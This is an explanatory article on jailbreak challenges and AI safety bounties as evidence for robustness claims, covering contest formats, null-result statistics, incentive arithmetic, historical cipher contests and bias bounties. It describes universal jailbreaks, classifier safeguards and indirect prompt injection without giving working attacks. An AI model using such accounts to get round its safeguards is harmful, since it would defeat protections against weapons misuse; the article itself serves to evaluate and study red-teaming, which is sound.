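# Public jailbreak challenges and model-behavior bounties as tests of AI robustness claims

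## What a jailbreak challenge is and what its result can show

In a jailbreak challenge, the developer of an AI model offers outsiders money to make the model break the developer's rules. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the rules often concern dangerous knowledge, such as how to produce a biological or chemical weapon. Developers cite the outcome as evidence that their protections work, especially when nobody wins. Cryptography companies earlier offered prizes to anyone who could break their ciphers, but specialists doubted that an unclaimed prize proved much. How much an unclaimed prize proves about an AI model depends on statistics and on who tried to win it.

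### Jailbreaks, safeguards and bounties

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. "Safeguards" here means everything a developer does to prevent misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Many developers add classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a design in which one classifier reads the user's message and another scores the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it before it is finished. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious use and limit who gets access.

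One forbidden paragraph from a model is of little use to someone who wants to make a weapon. That person needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. This is why there is interest in universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which a project takes many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the chance is higher, because a technique that works at one step will probably work at the next.

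Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty opens that work to outsiders through a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that meet published conditions. Software companies use bounties to find security holes. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Jailbreaks are harder to fit into this scheme because a model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next try, whereas a security hole tends to be either there or not. In its public bounty for AI safety risks, OpenAI requires that a hijack of an AI agent work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), and it leaves jailbreaks to separate private campaigns.

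### Three formats

An open challenge is a time-limited contest that anyone may enter, with a fixed target and fixed conditions for success. Anthropic ran one for a week in February 2025 and described it in its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic then decided which of the winning techniques counted as universal, and published the outcome three days after the challenge closed. The public could see whether anyone had won, but Anthropic had built the safeguards, set the questions, run the grader and written the account.

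Invite-only bounties usually require accepted applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), applicants see the test questions only after acceptance. They may say publicly that they are taking part, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, based on an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. The agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Secrecy makes sense here because publishing a working technique for extracting weapons knowledge would cause the harm the bounty is meant to prevent. But it also means that outsiders learn how a bounty ended only if the company chooses to tell them.

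In a contest on a third party's platform, an outside organisation writes the rules and often tests several developers' models at once. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs one such platform, the Arena. Any adult may enter, except people in five countries that Gray Swan excludes, and contestants may not share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes. The judges of its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, came from the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and contestants did not know which models they were attacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, has since published a paper on data from a large public contest with Gray Swan, several developers and the center's British counterpart.

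The developers still supply much of the money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the 2025 contest with the British institute. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 when Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). That contest is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, with vetted participants and non-disclosure agreements, so results from a third party's platform may not be made public.

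### The parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a developer's statement that its safeguards withstand a stated kind and amount of attack. "Our model is robust" does not qualify, because no contest could contradict it. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers state their safeguard requirements, the threat actors they have in mind and their assumptions. For a jailbreak challenge, that means specifying the system, the forbidden requests, the attackers, their effort and the threshold for success. A complete claim might be that a model, with the classifiers it had on 1 March, will not answer ten specified questions about biological weapons for anyone without laboratory training who spends less than 100 hours trying. An answer would count if it had at least half the detail that the same model gives with its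 safeguards off.

If any part changes, so does the claim. A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so a robustness figure means little without the system's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks. The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues themselves call impractical. The choice of questions also matters, because information on some topics is much harder to extract, and a developer who picks the questions may pick hard ones even in good faith.

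If experienced red teamers fail to jailbreak a model, a novice will probably fail too. But the red teamers' failure doesn't show whether a well-funded laboratory with its own computers and months to spare would succeed.

A reported total such as "thousands of hours" of effort depends on the rules used to count it. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from usage logs, calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports, and warned that it may be too high. They counted a participant as active after at least 15 queries and three blocks by the classifiers. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), counts only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for other purposes.

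The threshold for success varies most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty requires one prompt that, in a fresh chat, gets answers to all five questions without triggering moderation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's. An attack that answers six of the eight this well would meet that threshold but would not earn the full prize if the rules required all eight. Grading also introduces error. Sharma and colleagues found that their rubric did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from usable instructions, so it could score answers too high or too low.

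### The arithmetic of a null result

A null result is a challenge that ends with no qualifying success. It does not show that the success rate is zero. Surgeons made a similar inference from series of keyhole operations without a catastrophe, and Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a rule that the statistician James Hanley published in 1983.

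Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with n failures, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, seeing no events in n trials would have a probability below 5%. Eypasch examined surgical series that reported no loss of limb or life from injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds for these series ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

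If 200 people enter a jailbreak challenge and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, so up to 15 in every 1,000 comparable people might still break the model. Likewise, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate of up to 3 successes per 1,000 hours. A popular model faces far more than 1,000 hours of attack after release, and over 100,000 hours the bound allows up to 300 successes.

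These are worst cases, and the true figure may be far lower. But a challenge can also easily miss a much lower rate. If attackers succeed once per 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour challenge has about a 37% chance of ending without a winner, yet 100,000 hours of attacks would produce about 100 successes.

A clean record can still be strong evidence against common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same chance requires almost 30,000 trials. A challenge of ordinary size can therefore rule out a model that breaks easily, but it mostly cannot rule out rare failures with catastrophic consequences, which are the usual reason for holding a challenge about biological weapons.

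### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes that attempts are equally skilled, independent and representative of future attacks, but contests violate all three assumptions.

Entrants differ in skill. If only ten of 200 have any real chance, the effective n is ten, and the exact bound for those ten is 26% instead of 1.5%. Neither the number of entrants nor their qualifications reveal how many have a real chance. The best performer on the original Arena, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn.

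Attempts are not independent either. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if someone sends a hundred messages and adjusts each one to the last reply. If 200 people send 1,000 messages each, there are 200 trials, and dividing three by 200 gives a bound of 1.5%. Dividing three by the 200,000 messages would wrongly give 0.0015%, a thousand times lower. Different people's campaigns can also be correlated if they read the same forums and try the same ideas. A standard correction divides the number of campaigns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 200 entrants are equivalent to roughly 59 independent ones and the bound rises to about 5%. Gray Swan's ban on sharing jailbreaks during a contest presumably reduces this correlation.

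Participants also learn as they work, so later hours can be more likely to produce a break than earlier ones. In Anthropic's seven-day public demo, nobody cleared every level in the first five days, and then four participants did. For the same reason, it matters how the hours are divided among participants. If a break takes 40 hours of sustained work, 1,000 people working one hour each will never find it, while 25 people working 40 hours each might. The formula gives both contests the same bound because each totals 1,000 hours.

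The bound describes only the people who entered the challenge, and the most capable attackers may not be among them. A criminal has no reason to hand over a working technique for a prize, and a researcher may refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Gray Swan also bars automated tools from its Arena, though real attackers can use them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack leading models now that the work has become more technical.

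Other contest conditions may make a jailbreak look easier than it would be in practice. Anthropic points out that participants learned immediately from its automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, whereas in ordinary service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix vulnerabilities as it noticed them. There is no formula for weighing these effects against the absence of experts.

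As a partial remedy, Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same attack on a model known to be weak and recording how often it succeeds. Suppose a campaign breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the target is weak by nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. If they are 10% and 5%, the odds hardly change, because these attackers would probably have failed against weak safeguards too. Contests on several models provide a rough control, since contestants who fail against one model may have broken another in the same contest. A bounty on a single model has no such control unless the developer adds one.

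### What a prize buys

Money partly determines whether able people enter and how long they stay. If the prize is $25,000 and an attacker thinks she has a 1% chance of winning, her expected winnings are $250, which pays for five hours at $50 an hour. If she expects to need 100 hours, she must think her chance is at least 20% for her expected winnings to cover her time.

A "first finder only" rule lowers each entrant's expected payout further. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten of its questions for GPT-5, and it kept the same prize and rule for its GPT-5.5 bounty. Suppose 200 people enter, each with an independent 1% chance of finding such a jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them does is 87%. Only one can collect, so each has about a 0.43% chance of winning. That makes the expected payout $108, or a little over two hours' work. Each additional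 entrant lowers that amount and gives everyone less reason to persist.

The prize also limits how much labour the organiser can expect to buy. At $50 an hour, $25,000 pays for 500 hours in total across all participants. Any further hours come from people who work for less or for other reasons, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. Gray Swan appeals to these motives by offering training certificates and a route into paid testing. A non-disclosure agreement takes away much of the reputation that participants could gain. OpenAI has since doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, but an attacker with a 1% chance of winning can still expect only $500 on average, or ten hours' pay, before allowing for rivals.

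Payment rules also affect what people look for. In Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, an answer qualified for payment if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Anyone who met that threshold had no financial reason to continue, and Sharma and colleagues concede that participants might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive.

### What a single success refutes

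One verified success disproves any claim that nobody can break the safeguards, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Kaur argues that reproducing a harmful output shows that the model can produce it, whereas failing to elicit one gives almost no evidence about whether another procedure would have succeeded.

A claim about how much work a jailbreak takes is harder to refute than a claim of invulnerability. Suppose the 1,000-hour challenge yields one success instead of none. The 95% upper bound on the success rate rises only from 3 to about 4.7 per 1,000 hours. The corresponding lower bound rises from zero to roughly one per 20,000 hours, which refutes the claim of invulnerability. But a developer who claimed only that a jailbreak takes hundreds of hours of skilled work can still maintain that claim. To refute it, someone would have to break the system repeatedly, quickly, or with little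 skill.

Even then, other people can copy a jailbreak that may have taken 500 hours to find. A claim that jailbreaking takes a lot of effort therefore holds for a given technique only while that technique stays private. After that, it depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability. The AI Security Institute counts this maintenance among the safeguards and advises developers to reassess regularly, since a system that was robust enough at release may no longer be so after new jailbreaks appear. A week-long challenge against frozen classifiers does not test this maintenance.

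## Cipher contests and bias bounties, 1997 to 2022

In the 1990s, companies that sold encryption products often offered a prize to anyone who could break them, and cited an unclaimed prize as proof that the product was secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier attacked the practice in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests" (1998), an essay in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Ben Rothke had made a similar case in a trade magazine the month before.

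### Schneier's objections

Schneier's first complaint was that contests are unfair to the attacker. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, and they count any weakness as a result, even one that nobody could exploit in practice. Contest organisers usually reveal much less and accept only one kind of success. Jaws Technologies, for example, published an encrypted file and offered a prize for the original text without explaining how its cipher worked. Few academic cryptographers will reverse-engineer a secret design, which Schneier found tedious, so the people best able to break such a cipher rarely look at it. He listed six systems, including the cipher on DVDs, that were broken within months of their designs becoming public, although some had been widely used for years.

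His most telling example is FEAL, a cipher from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed, but nobody won the contest. Their main methods generally require messages whose original text the attacker already knows, and contestants had only the encrypted file.

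Schneier also objected that nobody controls what contestants do. If ten people spend 100 hours each, the organiser can't tell whether they did 1,000 hours of analysis or the same 100 hours repeated ten times. The organiser also can't tell whether any of them was competent. The same problem undermines the 3/n bound on a null result.

Schneier also considered how much work a prize would pay for. At $125 an hour, which he called a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst, $10,000 pays for 80 hours, too few even to read through a product's code. A $100,000 prize pays for 20 weeks, which he thought might be worth a look but was still too short for a thorough job. He found the sum interesting only at $1 million, or about four years of work. Even then, the cryptanalyst might find nothing, lose to a faster rival, or find that the company refused to pay. She could earn more reliably as a consultant,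 or publish a paper on a system that people actually used.

Schneier illustrated how little an unclaimed prize proves by imagining a $10,000 offer to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If nobody did it, perhaps no competent burglar had heard of the offer, or perhaps one had got in and decided to come back when the house held something worth more than $10,000. A reader on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1998) thought this last possibility deserved to be a separate objection. He argued that some people who could break a product would keep quiet until it was on sale and then use what they knew for a much larger reward.

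An organiser can answer some of these complaints. Schneier offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his own cipher, Twofish, by anyone other than its designers. The design was public, and any finding could win, however minor. But the best criticism would always win, so the prize could not go unclaimed and Schneier could not have used the contest to announce that Twofish had survived. He thought the only real measure of a system's trustworthiness was how much analysis it had received. People trusted the leading ciphers after years or decades of published attempts to break them, most of them made without prize money.

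### Contests that priced a known attack

Schneier made an exception for the challenges run by the security company RSA. In some of these, contestants had to factor a large number into primes, which is the obvious way to break the RSA cipher. In others, they had to recover the key to a message encrypted with a known cipher, such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s.

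The cipher designs and the method of attack were public. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Anyone can find the right one by trying them all, given enough time. A machine that tests a billion keys a second needs about 2.3 years to try the full set and half that on average to find the key. In 1997, volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet solved the first DES challenge. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, solved another in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build.

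These contests were informative because somebody won them. The wins showed how much work it takes to break DES, which makes it possible to estimate the work for other key lengths. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 64-bit key takes 256 times as much work as DES's 56-bit key by the same method. Schneier thought the prize hardly mattered, since researchers were already interested in factoring and key searches.

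Even a price obtained this way goes out of date. In another essay from the same year, Schneier noted that a 56-bit key had been long enough in the mid-1970s. He also recalled the writer Martin Gardner's 1977 claim that nobody would ever factor a 129-digit number, which was disproved in 1994 when somebody factored one.

A jailbreak challenge resembles the FEAL contest more than the RSA challenges. The developer does not know which technique will work, so no formula relates the hours spent to the strength of the safeguards.

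### Telegram's contests

In December 2013, the new messaging app Telegram offered $200,000 in bitcoin to anyone who could decipher its traffic. Many cryptographers distrusted the app's encryption protocol, MTProto, which Telegram had designed itself. The Next Web (2013) reported that Telegram's backer, Pavel Durov, was funding the prize, and called the contest a likely "win-win" because it would either strengthen public confidence or reveal weaknesses.

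In Telegram's contest, a user called Paul sent a user called Nick a daily message containing a secret email address. To win, a contestant had to decipher the address and send an email to it describing the attack. Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* promised contestants a detailed description of the protocol, the app's source code and a live log of all Paul's traffic, which met Schneier's demand for an open design. Telegram also made only a modest claim in advance, that if nobody won, it would have "indirect evidence that decrypting our traffic is no easy task".

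But the rules did not let contestants run Telegram's server or place themselves between Paul and Nick, as a hostile government or a corrupt employee might. Contestants could study the traffic and send altered packets to the server. Telegram said it would provide tools for more complicated attacks if nobody had won by March 2014.

Moxie Marlinspike, a cryptographer whose messaging app competed with Telegram, objected that these terms excluded realistic attacks. To show this, he designed a deliberately bad protocol and challenged Telegram's developers to break it under similar conditions. In it, one user sent another an encryption key without proof of whose key it was. An attacker who could intercept and change the message could have substituted a different key, but a contestant with only a log of past traffic could not. If such a weak protocol could survive the contest, surviving it was not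 evidence that MTProto was secure.

A flaw of the kind he had in mind turned up within days. Users of Telegram's "secret chats" could check for an eavesdropper by comparing pictures that their phones generated from the shared key. Different pictures meant that someone was intercepting the chat. A user of the Russian technology site Habrahabr, known as x7mz, noticed that whoever controlled the server could choose certain numbers it sent to each phone so that the pictures matched anyway. In *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013), Telegram acknowledged the weakness but said the threat had remained theoretical because it had always controlled its own server. It paid x7mz $100,000, though the discovery would not have helped him decipher Paul's messages or win the contest. It also offered between $500 and $100,000 or more for any report that led it to change its code or configuration.

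Nobody won the $200,000. Later in 2014, Telegram offered $300,000 in a second contest and let contestants act as the server, which answered much of Marlinspike's objection. The targets were two simulated users who carried out every recommended security check and stopped accepting messages as soon as a check failed, though real users may be less careful. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* announced the following February that nobody had claimed this prize either.

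Jakobsen and Orlandi later reported another flaw in MTProto. Defense One (2016) quoted Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley's International Computer Science Institute, who called the flaw theoretical but "a huge red flag" about Telegram's home-made design. Telegram said a future patch would address it. Neither flaw showed that anyone had read a real conversation, so neither disproved Telegram's narrow claim about intercepted traffic. But outsiders found both flaws by examining the design, and neither finding met the conditions for a contest prize. Telegram's open-ended offer to pay for any report that made it change its code suited such discoveries better.

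### An unclaimed reward as a minimum price

Schneier's arithmetic also works in reverse. If somebody could break a product with $5,000 worth of effort, a $10,000 reward ought to tempt her, so an unclaimed reward suggests that breaking the product costs more than the reward. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) used this idea to measure security by a system's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. If that cost is $1,000, the system can safely protect $100 from a thief who wants money, unless the thief can use the same attack ten times or more.

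Schechter wanted to help buyers, who cannot tell secure software from insecure software and so will not pay extra for security. He proposed that a developer offer a fixed reward for every distinct vulnerability, repair each one and continue until the reports stop. The developer could then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward. He thought RSA's rewards of up to $200,000 had set a "reassuring lower bound" on the cost of breaking its cipher and might have helped the cipher become a standard.

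To avoid overpaying, the developer could start with a small reward and raise it gradually. A tester who waited for a larger reward would risk losing it to someone else. The developer could also buy a vulnerability in a competitor's product. If it paid $100 for that vulnerability while its own $250 reward went unclaimed, it would have evidence that its own product was harder to break.

An unclaimed bounty suggests a minimum price for a successful attack. Suppose an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability q, so a success costs C/q on average. If the developer pays R for every success, trying is worthwhile when C/q is less than R. If capable people know about the offer and nobody claims it, C/q is probably above R for all of them. If the developer pays only the first finder, and a successful attacker has probability s of being first, trying is worthwhile only when C/q is less than sR.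 With a $25,000 prize and an even chance of being first, the minimum price is $12,500 instead of $25,000.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) examined what this scheme requires. Testers will not take the time to learn a complex product unless they expect the offer to last. They must also trust the developer to pay, since a dishonest one could claim that it already knew about a flaw or that the flaw was trivial. Ozment, like Schechter, therefore relied on a trusted third party to verify reports, rank their severity and pay for them. Ozment also wanted the third party to hold the reward money in escrow.

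The hardest requirement to meet is that the reward exceed what an attacker could gain elsewhere. Ozment acknowledged that a developer will never hear about a flaw if its finder would rather exploit it, or if the black market pays more. The information that a widely used product protects is almost certainly worth more than any reward its developer will offer. A tester might also report a flaw, collect the reward, and sell the flaw to criminals before the developer can fix it. Ozment suggested withholding part of the payment if this happened, but he did not think that solved the problem. He thought the reward was mainly useful for comparing one product with another.

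An unclaimed reward is thus better evidence than Schneier allowed, but it supports a minimum attack cost no higher than the reward. Telegram's $200,000 could show at most that reading Paul's messages by the permitted methods cost about that much. The scheme also depends on attackers wanting money, so an unclaimed prize does not establish any minimum cost for someone who wants a biological weapon.

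### Twitter's bias bounty

Bounties for flaws in an AI model's behaviour, rather than in the software around it, began as a response to bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces the idea to two articles published in 2018. In 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. They recommended that developers try bounties for both bias and safety problems, to give more people a reason to scrutinise AI systems.

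Twitter held the first bias bounty the next year. It had been cropping image previews with a model that predicted where people would look first. In 2020 users noticed that the model seemed to favour white faces over black ones, including one white politician's over Barack Obama's. Twitter's own analysis confirmed that the model did not treat everyone equally, and in May 2021 the company started showing standard-sized photos uncropped. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) announced the contest, which ran from 30 July to 6 August. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, could examine the model and its code and submit evidence of harm. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty, which did not accept reports of bias.

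Entrants had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered and supply the code and data needed to reproduce it. They also proposed a score for their own entry, using a rubric that Kucenko and colleagues describe. Each harm started with points based on its type. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than those that required a doctored picture, and stereotyping, denigration or under-representation earned more than damage to someone's reputation or finances. Four judges then applied multipliers for severity, the number of people affected and how well the entrant had demonstrated the harm. They also considered how likely the harm was for ordinary pictures, and how little skill an attacker needed for doctored ones. Creativity also counted toward the score.

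First prize was $3,500, second was $1,000 and third was $500. The most innovative and most generalisable entries won $1,000 each, bringing the total to $7,000. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student in Switzerland, altered pictures of faces to see which changes made the model rate them as more eye-catching. Hypebeast's *Twitter's Image-Cropping Algorithm Favors Younger, Slimmer and Lighter Faces, Competition Winner Finds* quotes his summary, in which he reported that the model preferred people who looked slim and young, with light or warm-coloured skin and stereotypically feminine features. The runner-up found that the model rarely chose people with white hair in group photos, and the third-placed entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

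In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, two of the organisers wrote that the rubric had been the hardest part. It had to be specific enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms nobody had anticipated. They concluded that the biases were embedded in the model and often came from its training data, which recorded where people looked in pictures. Twitter said it would continue to phase out this kind of cropping and would use the rubric in its own risk assessments. Kucenko and colleagues found no later public bias bounty from Twitter or X. They identified only five bias bounty programmes from any organisation up to late 2024, and the largest prize pool they reported was $24,000.

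Twitter had already admitted that its model was biased, so the contest could hardly have proved it unbiased. Entrants were adding to a list of known faults, and Twitter could learn something from even a weak entry. But Twitter risked little by opening this particular model. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, written for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril called the cropping model relatively unimportant and pointed out that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. He argued that opening the algorithm that selects what users see would have been more significant.

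Kayser-Bril also questioned the pay. Twitter received more than 30 entries, so about 25 entrants got nothing. A member of its ethics team said that finding all these biases would have taken the company a year. Twitter paid entrants a total of about what a software engineer earns in two weeks. Kayser-Bril put the average reward for a security flaw at over $10,000. He argued that the gap exists because customers and regulators punish companies for security failures, while the people an algorithm treats unfairly are often not the company's paying customers.

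### Who decides what counts as harm

The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, studied whether the methods of security bounties could be used to find algorithmic harms. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms* (Kenway, François et al., 2022) draws on interviews with people who ran bounty programmes and on a case study of Twitter's contest. It warns that a bounty is only one part of how a company finds and fixes faults, and that reports are of little use unless the company has staff and procedures to assess and act on them.

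The study also sets out the choices a bounty's designers must make, including who may take part, how much access participants get, whether they are paid when they find nothing, how long the programme runs and whether they may publish their findings. Companies usually have a right to keep reports secret, and Kenway and colleagues found that bounty platforms tend to side with the companies because they are the platforms' customers. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), the study proposed guaranteeing some form of public disclosure and giving outside researchers better protection.

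Kucenko and colleagues relay several criticisms of Twitter's contest. Twitter neither credited nor paid the users who had first complained about the cropping. It did not publish the winners' scores, so nobody else could see how the judges had applied the rubric. The multiplier for the number of people affected also discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as transgender people. If two harms were otherwise identical but one had a reach multiplier of 1 and the other had 2, the entrant who reported the less common harm would receive half as many points.

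*Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a paper on bounties and harms to queer people, objects more broadly that companies write the rubric and decide how severe each finding is, while the public rarely has any say. The same objection applies to a developer that sets the questions in its own jailbreak challenge and grades the answers.

### A bounty that checks its own results

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth's *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) replaces the judges with software. The framework applies to models that predict something whose true value is on record, such as a person's income in census data. It defines bias narrowly, as making more errors than necessary for some group of people.

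An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group and a model that makes better predictions for that group than the existing model does. Requiring a better model prevents entrants from claiming a reward for cases that are hard for any model. For example, a face recognition model will do badly on photos of covered faces, but that is no evidence of a fault if no other model can do better.

The organiser tests each submission on held-out records, which it has kept back from training. It measures μ, the share of all records that belong to the group, and Δ, the amount by which h reduces the error within the group. Both must be large enough to rule out luck. Entrants learn something from every acceptance or rejection and could gradually tailor their submissions to the held-out records, so the framework includes statistical protection against this.

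If a submission passes, the software merges it. The updated model uses h for members of the group and f for everyone else. Nothing changes outside the group, so the overall error falls by exactly the improvement within the group times the group's share of the data:

new error = old error − μΔ

Suppose the group makes up 10% of the data and h reduces its error from 30% to 20%. Then μ and Δ are both 0.1, and the overall error falls by 0.01, or one percentage point.

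Groups can overlap, so a later fix might harm people whom an earlier one helped. To prevent this, the software can go back to using a previous version of the model for the earlier group. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that once the software accepts an improvement for a group, later changes can't raise that group's error by more than a small amount.

The formula also limits the number of fixes the organiser can accept and the total payout, because error can't fall below zero. If a model starts with an error of 20% and the organiser accepts only fixes that reduce it by at least one percentage point, at most 20 fixes can qualify. At $1,000 per percentage point, the organiser will never pay more than $20,000.

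When submissions stop passing, either the model is as accurate as the available information allows, or the entrants can't find the improvements that remain. If many people have tried and the model's error on a group is still high, that is evidence that the organiser needs better data about the group.

The framework can't find biases that are already in the data. If the records omit part of a group, or leave out the facts that would make its members predictable, a model can pass every test and still treat them badly. This is a serious limit for a model like Twitter's cropping model, which learned from records of where people looked. If people look longer at young, slim faces, a model that favours those faces is accurate. Kulynych's entry, which Twitter's judges ranked first, would have earned nothing under this framework.

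### Why jailbreaks are harder to verify

A jailbreak would also earn almost nothing. Under the framework, the payout for a fault depends on how often it appears in ordinary data, and jailbreaks are rare there. Suppose one message in ten million contains a jailbreak that always works. Fixing it reduces the overall error by at most 0.0000001, which is worth one cent at $1,000 per percentage point. A sample of normal traffic would probably not contain the jailbreak, but it is dangerous because an attacker can choose to send it every time.

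Attackers respond to a repair by trying something else, whereas census records do not change when a model improves. A collection of known jailbreaks held back to test repairs therefore stops being representative as soon as the developer relies on it.

Grading is also harder. A person's income is in the records, so a program can count the errors. But experts have to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone make a weapon, and in Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks, grades based on the rubric were sometimes wrong.

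Someone who submits a jailbreak does not also supply a better model, so the developer has to devise the repair. A stricter classifier may block harmless requests too, so making a model safer can make it less useful to ordinary users, a tradeoff the bias framework avoids. Each fix in that framework also removes part of a known and finite error, so the organiser can state the maximum number of fixes in advance. Jailbreaks have no such limit, and the developer cannot learn from repairing one how many remain.

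## Model behavior ruled out of bug bounties, and tested at public events, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and opened a feedback contest the same day. Under the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), adult users could report harmful or untruthful answers until the end of December. Up to twenty winners would each receive $500 in credit for OpenAI's developer services, a maximum of $10,000 in total. Three OpenAI employees chose the winners.

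Judges in OpenAI's ChatGPT contest based a third of each entry's score on whether it helped the company understand harms that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", and they used the same criterion to break ties. The rest of the score depended on novelty and on ideas for gathering feedback from a wider range of people. An elaborate jailbreak might have scored well for novelty but for little else. Like Twitter the year before, OpenAI assumed that its system had faults and gave prizes for the most useful reports of them, so no result could have shown that ChatGPT was safe.

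### The exclusion of jailbreaks

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI announced a standing bug bounty, run with the platform Bugcrowd. It offered $200 for minor security flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, but nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote in the programme's text that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted that day in SiliconANGLE, 2023), and that dealing with them often takes substantial research.

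OpenAI made one exception, for prompts and answers whose content had an "additional directly verifiable security impact", according to launch rules quoted by TechTarget. A prompt that exposed another customer's data might qualify, while one that got ChatGPT to explain how to hurt somebody would not. OpenAI asked people to report the second kind of problem through a separate web form, without pay. In a later version of the programme's text, it promised bounty hunters a quick first response, and credit if they were the first to report a flaw that led to a change. It made no such promises to people who used the form, saying only that its researchers could use their reports to improve the model.

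Google and Microsoft set similar limits that autumn. Microsoft went first, launching a bounty on 12 October for the chatbot in its Bing search engine and related products. Microsoft (2023) offered up to $15,000, and BetaNews' *Security researchers can pocket financial rewards* (2023) reported that the company would pay only for flaws it rated critical or important. By late 2024 Microsoft had doubled the maximum to $30,000, and its terms ruled out most rewards for offensive or inaccurate answers and for attacks whose output only the attacker sees.

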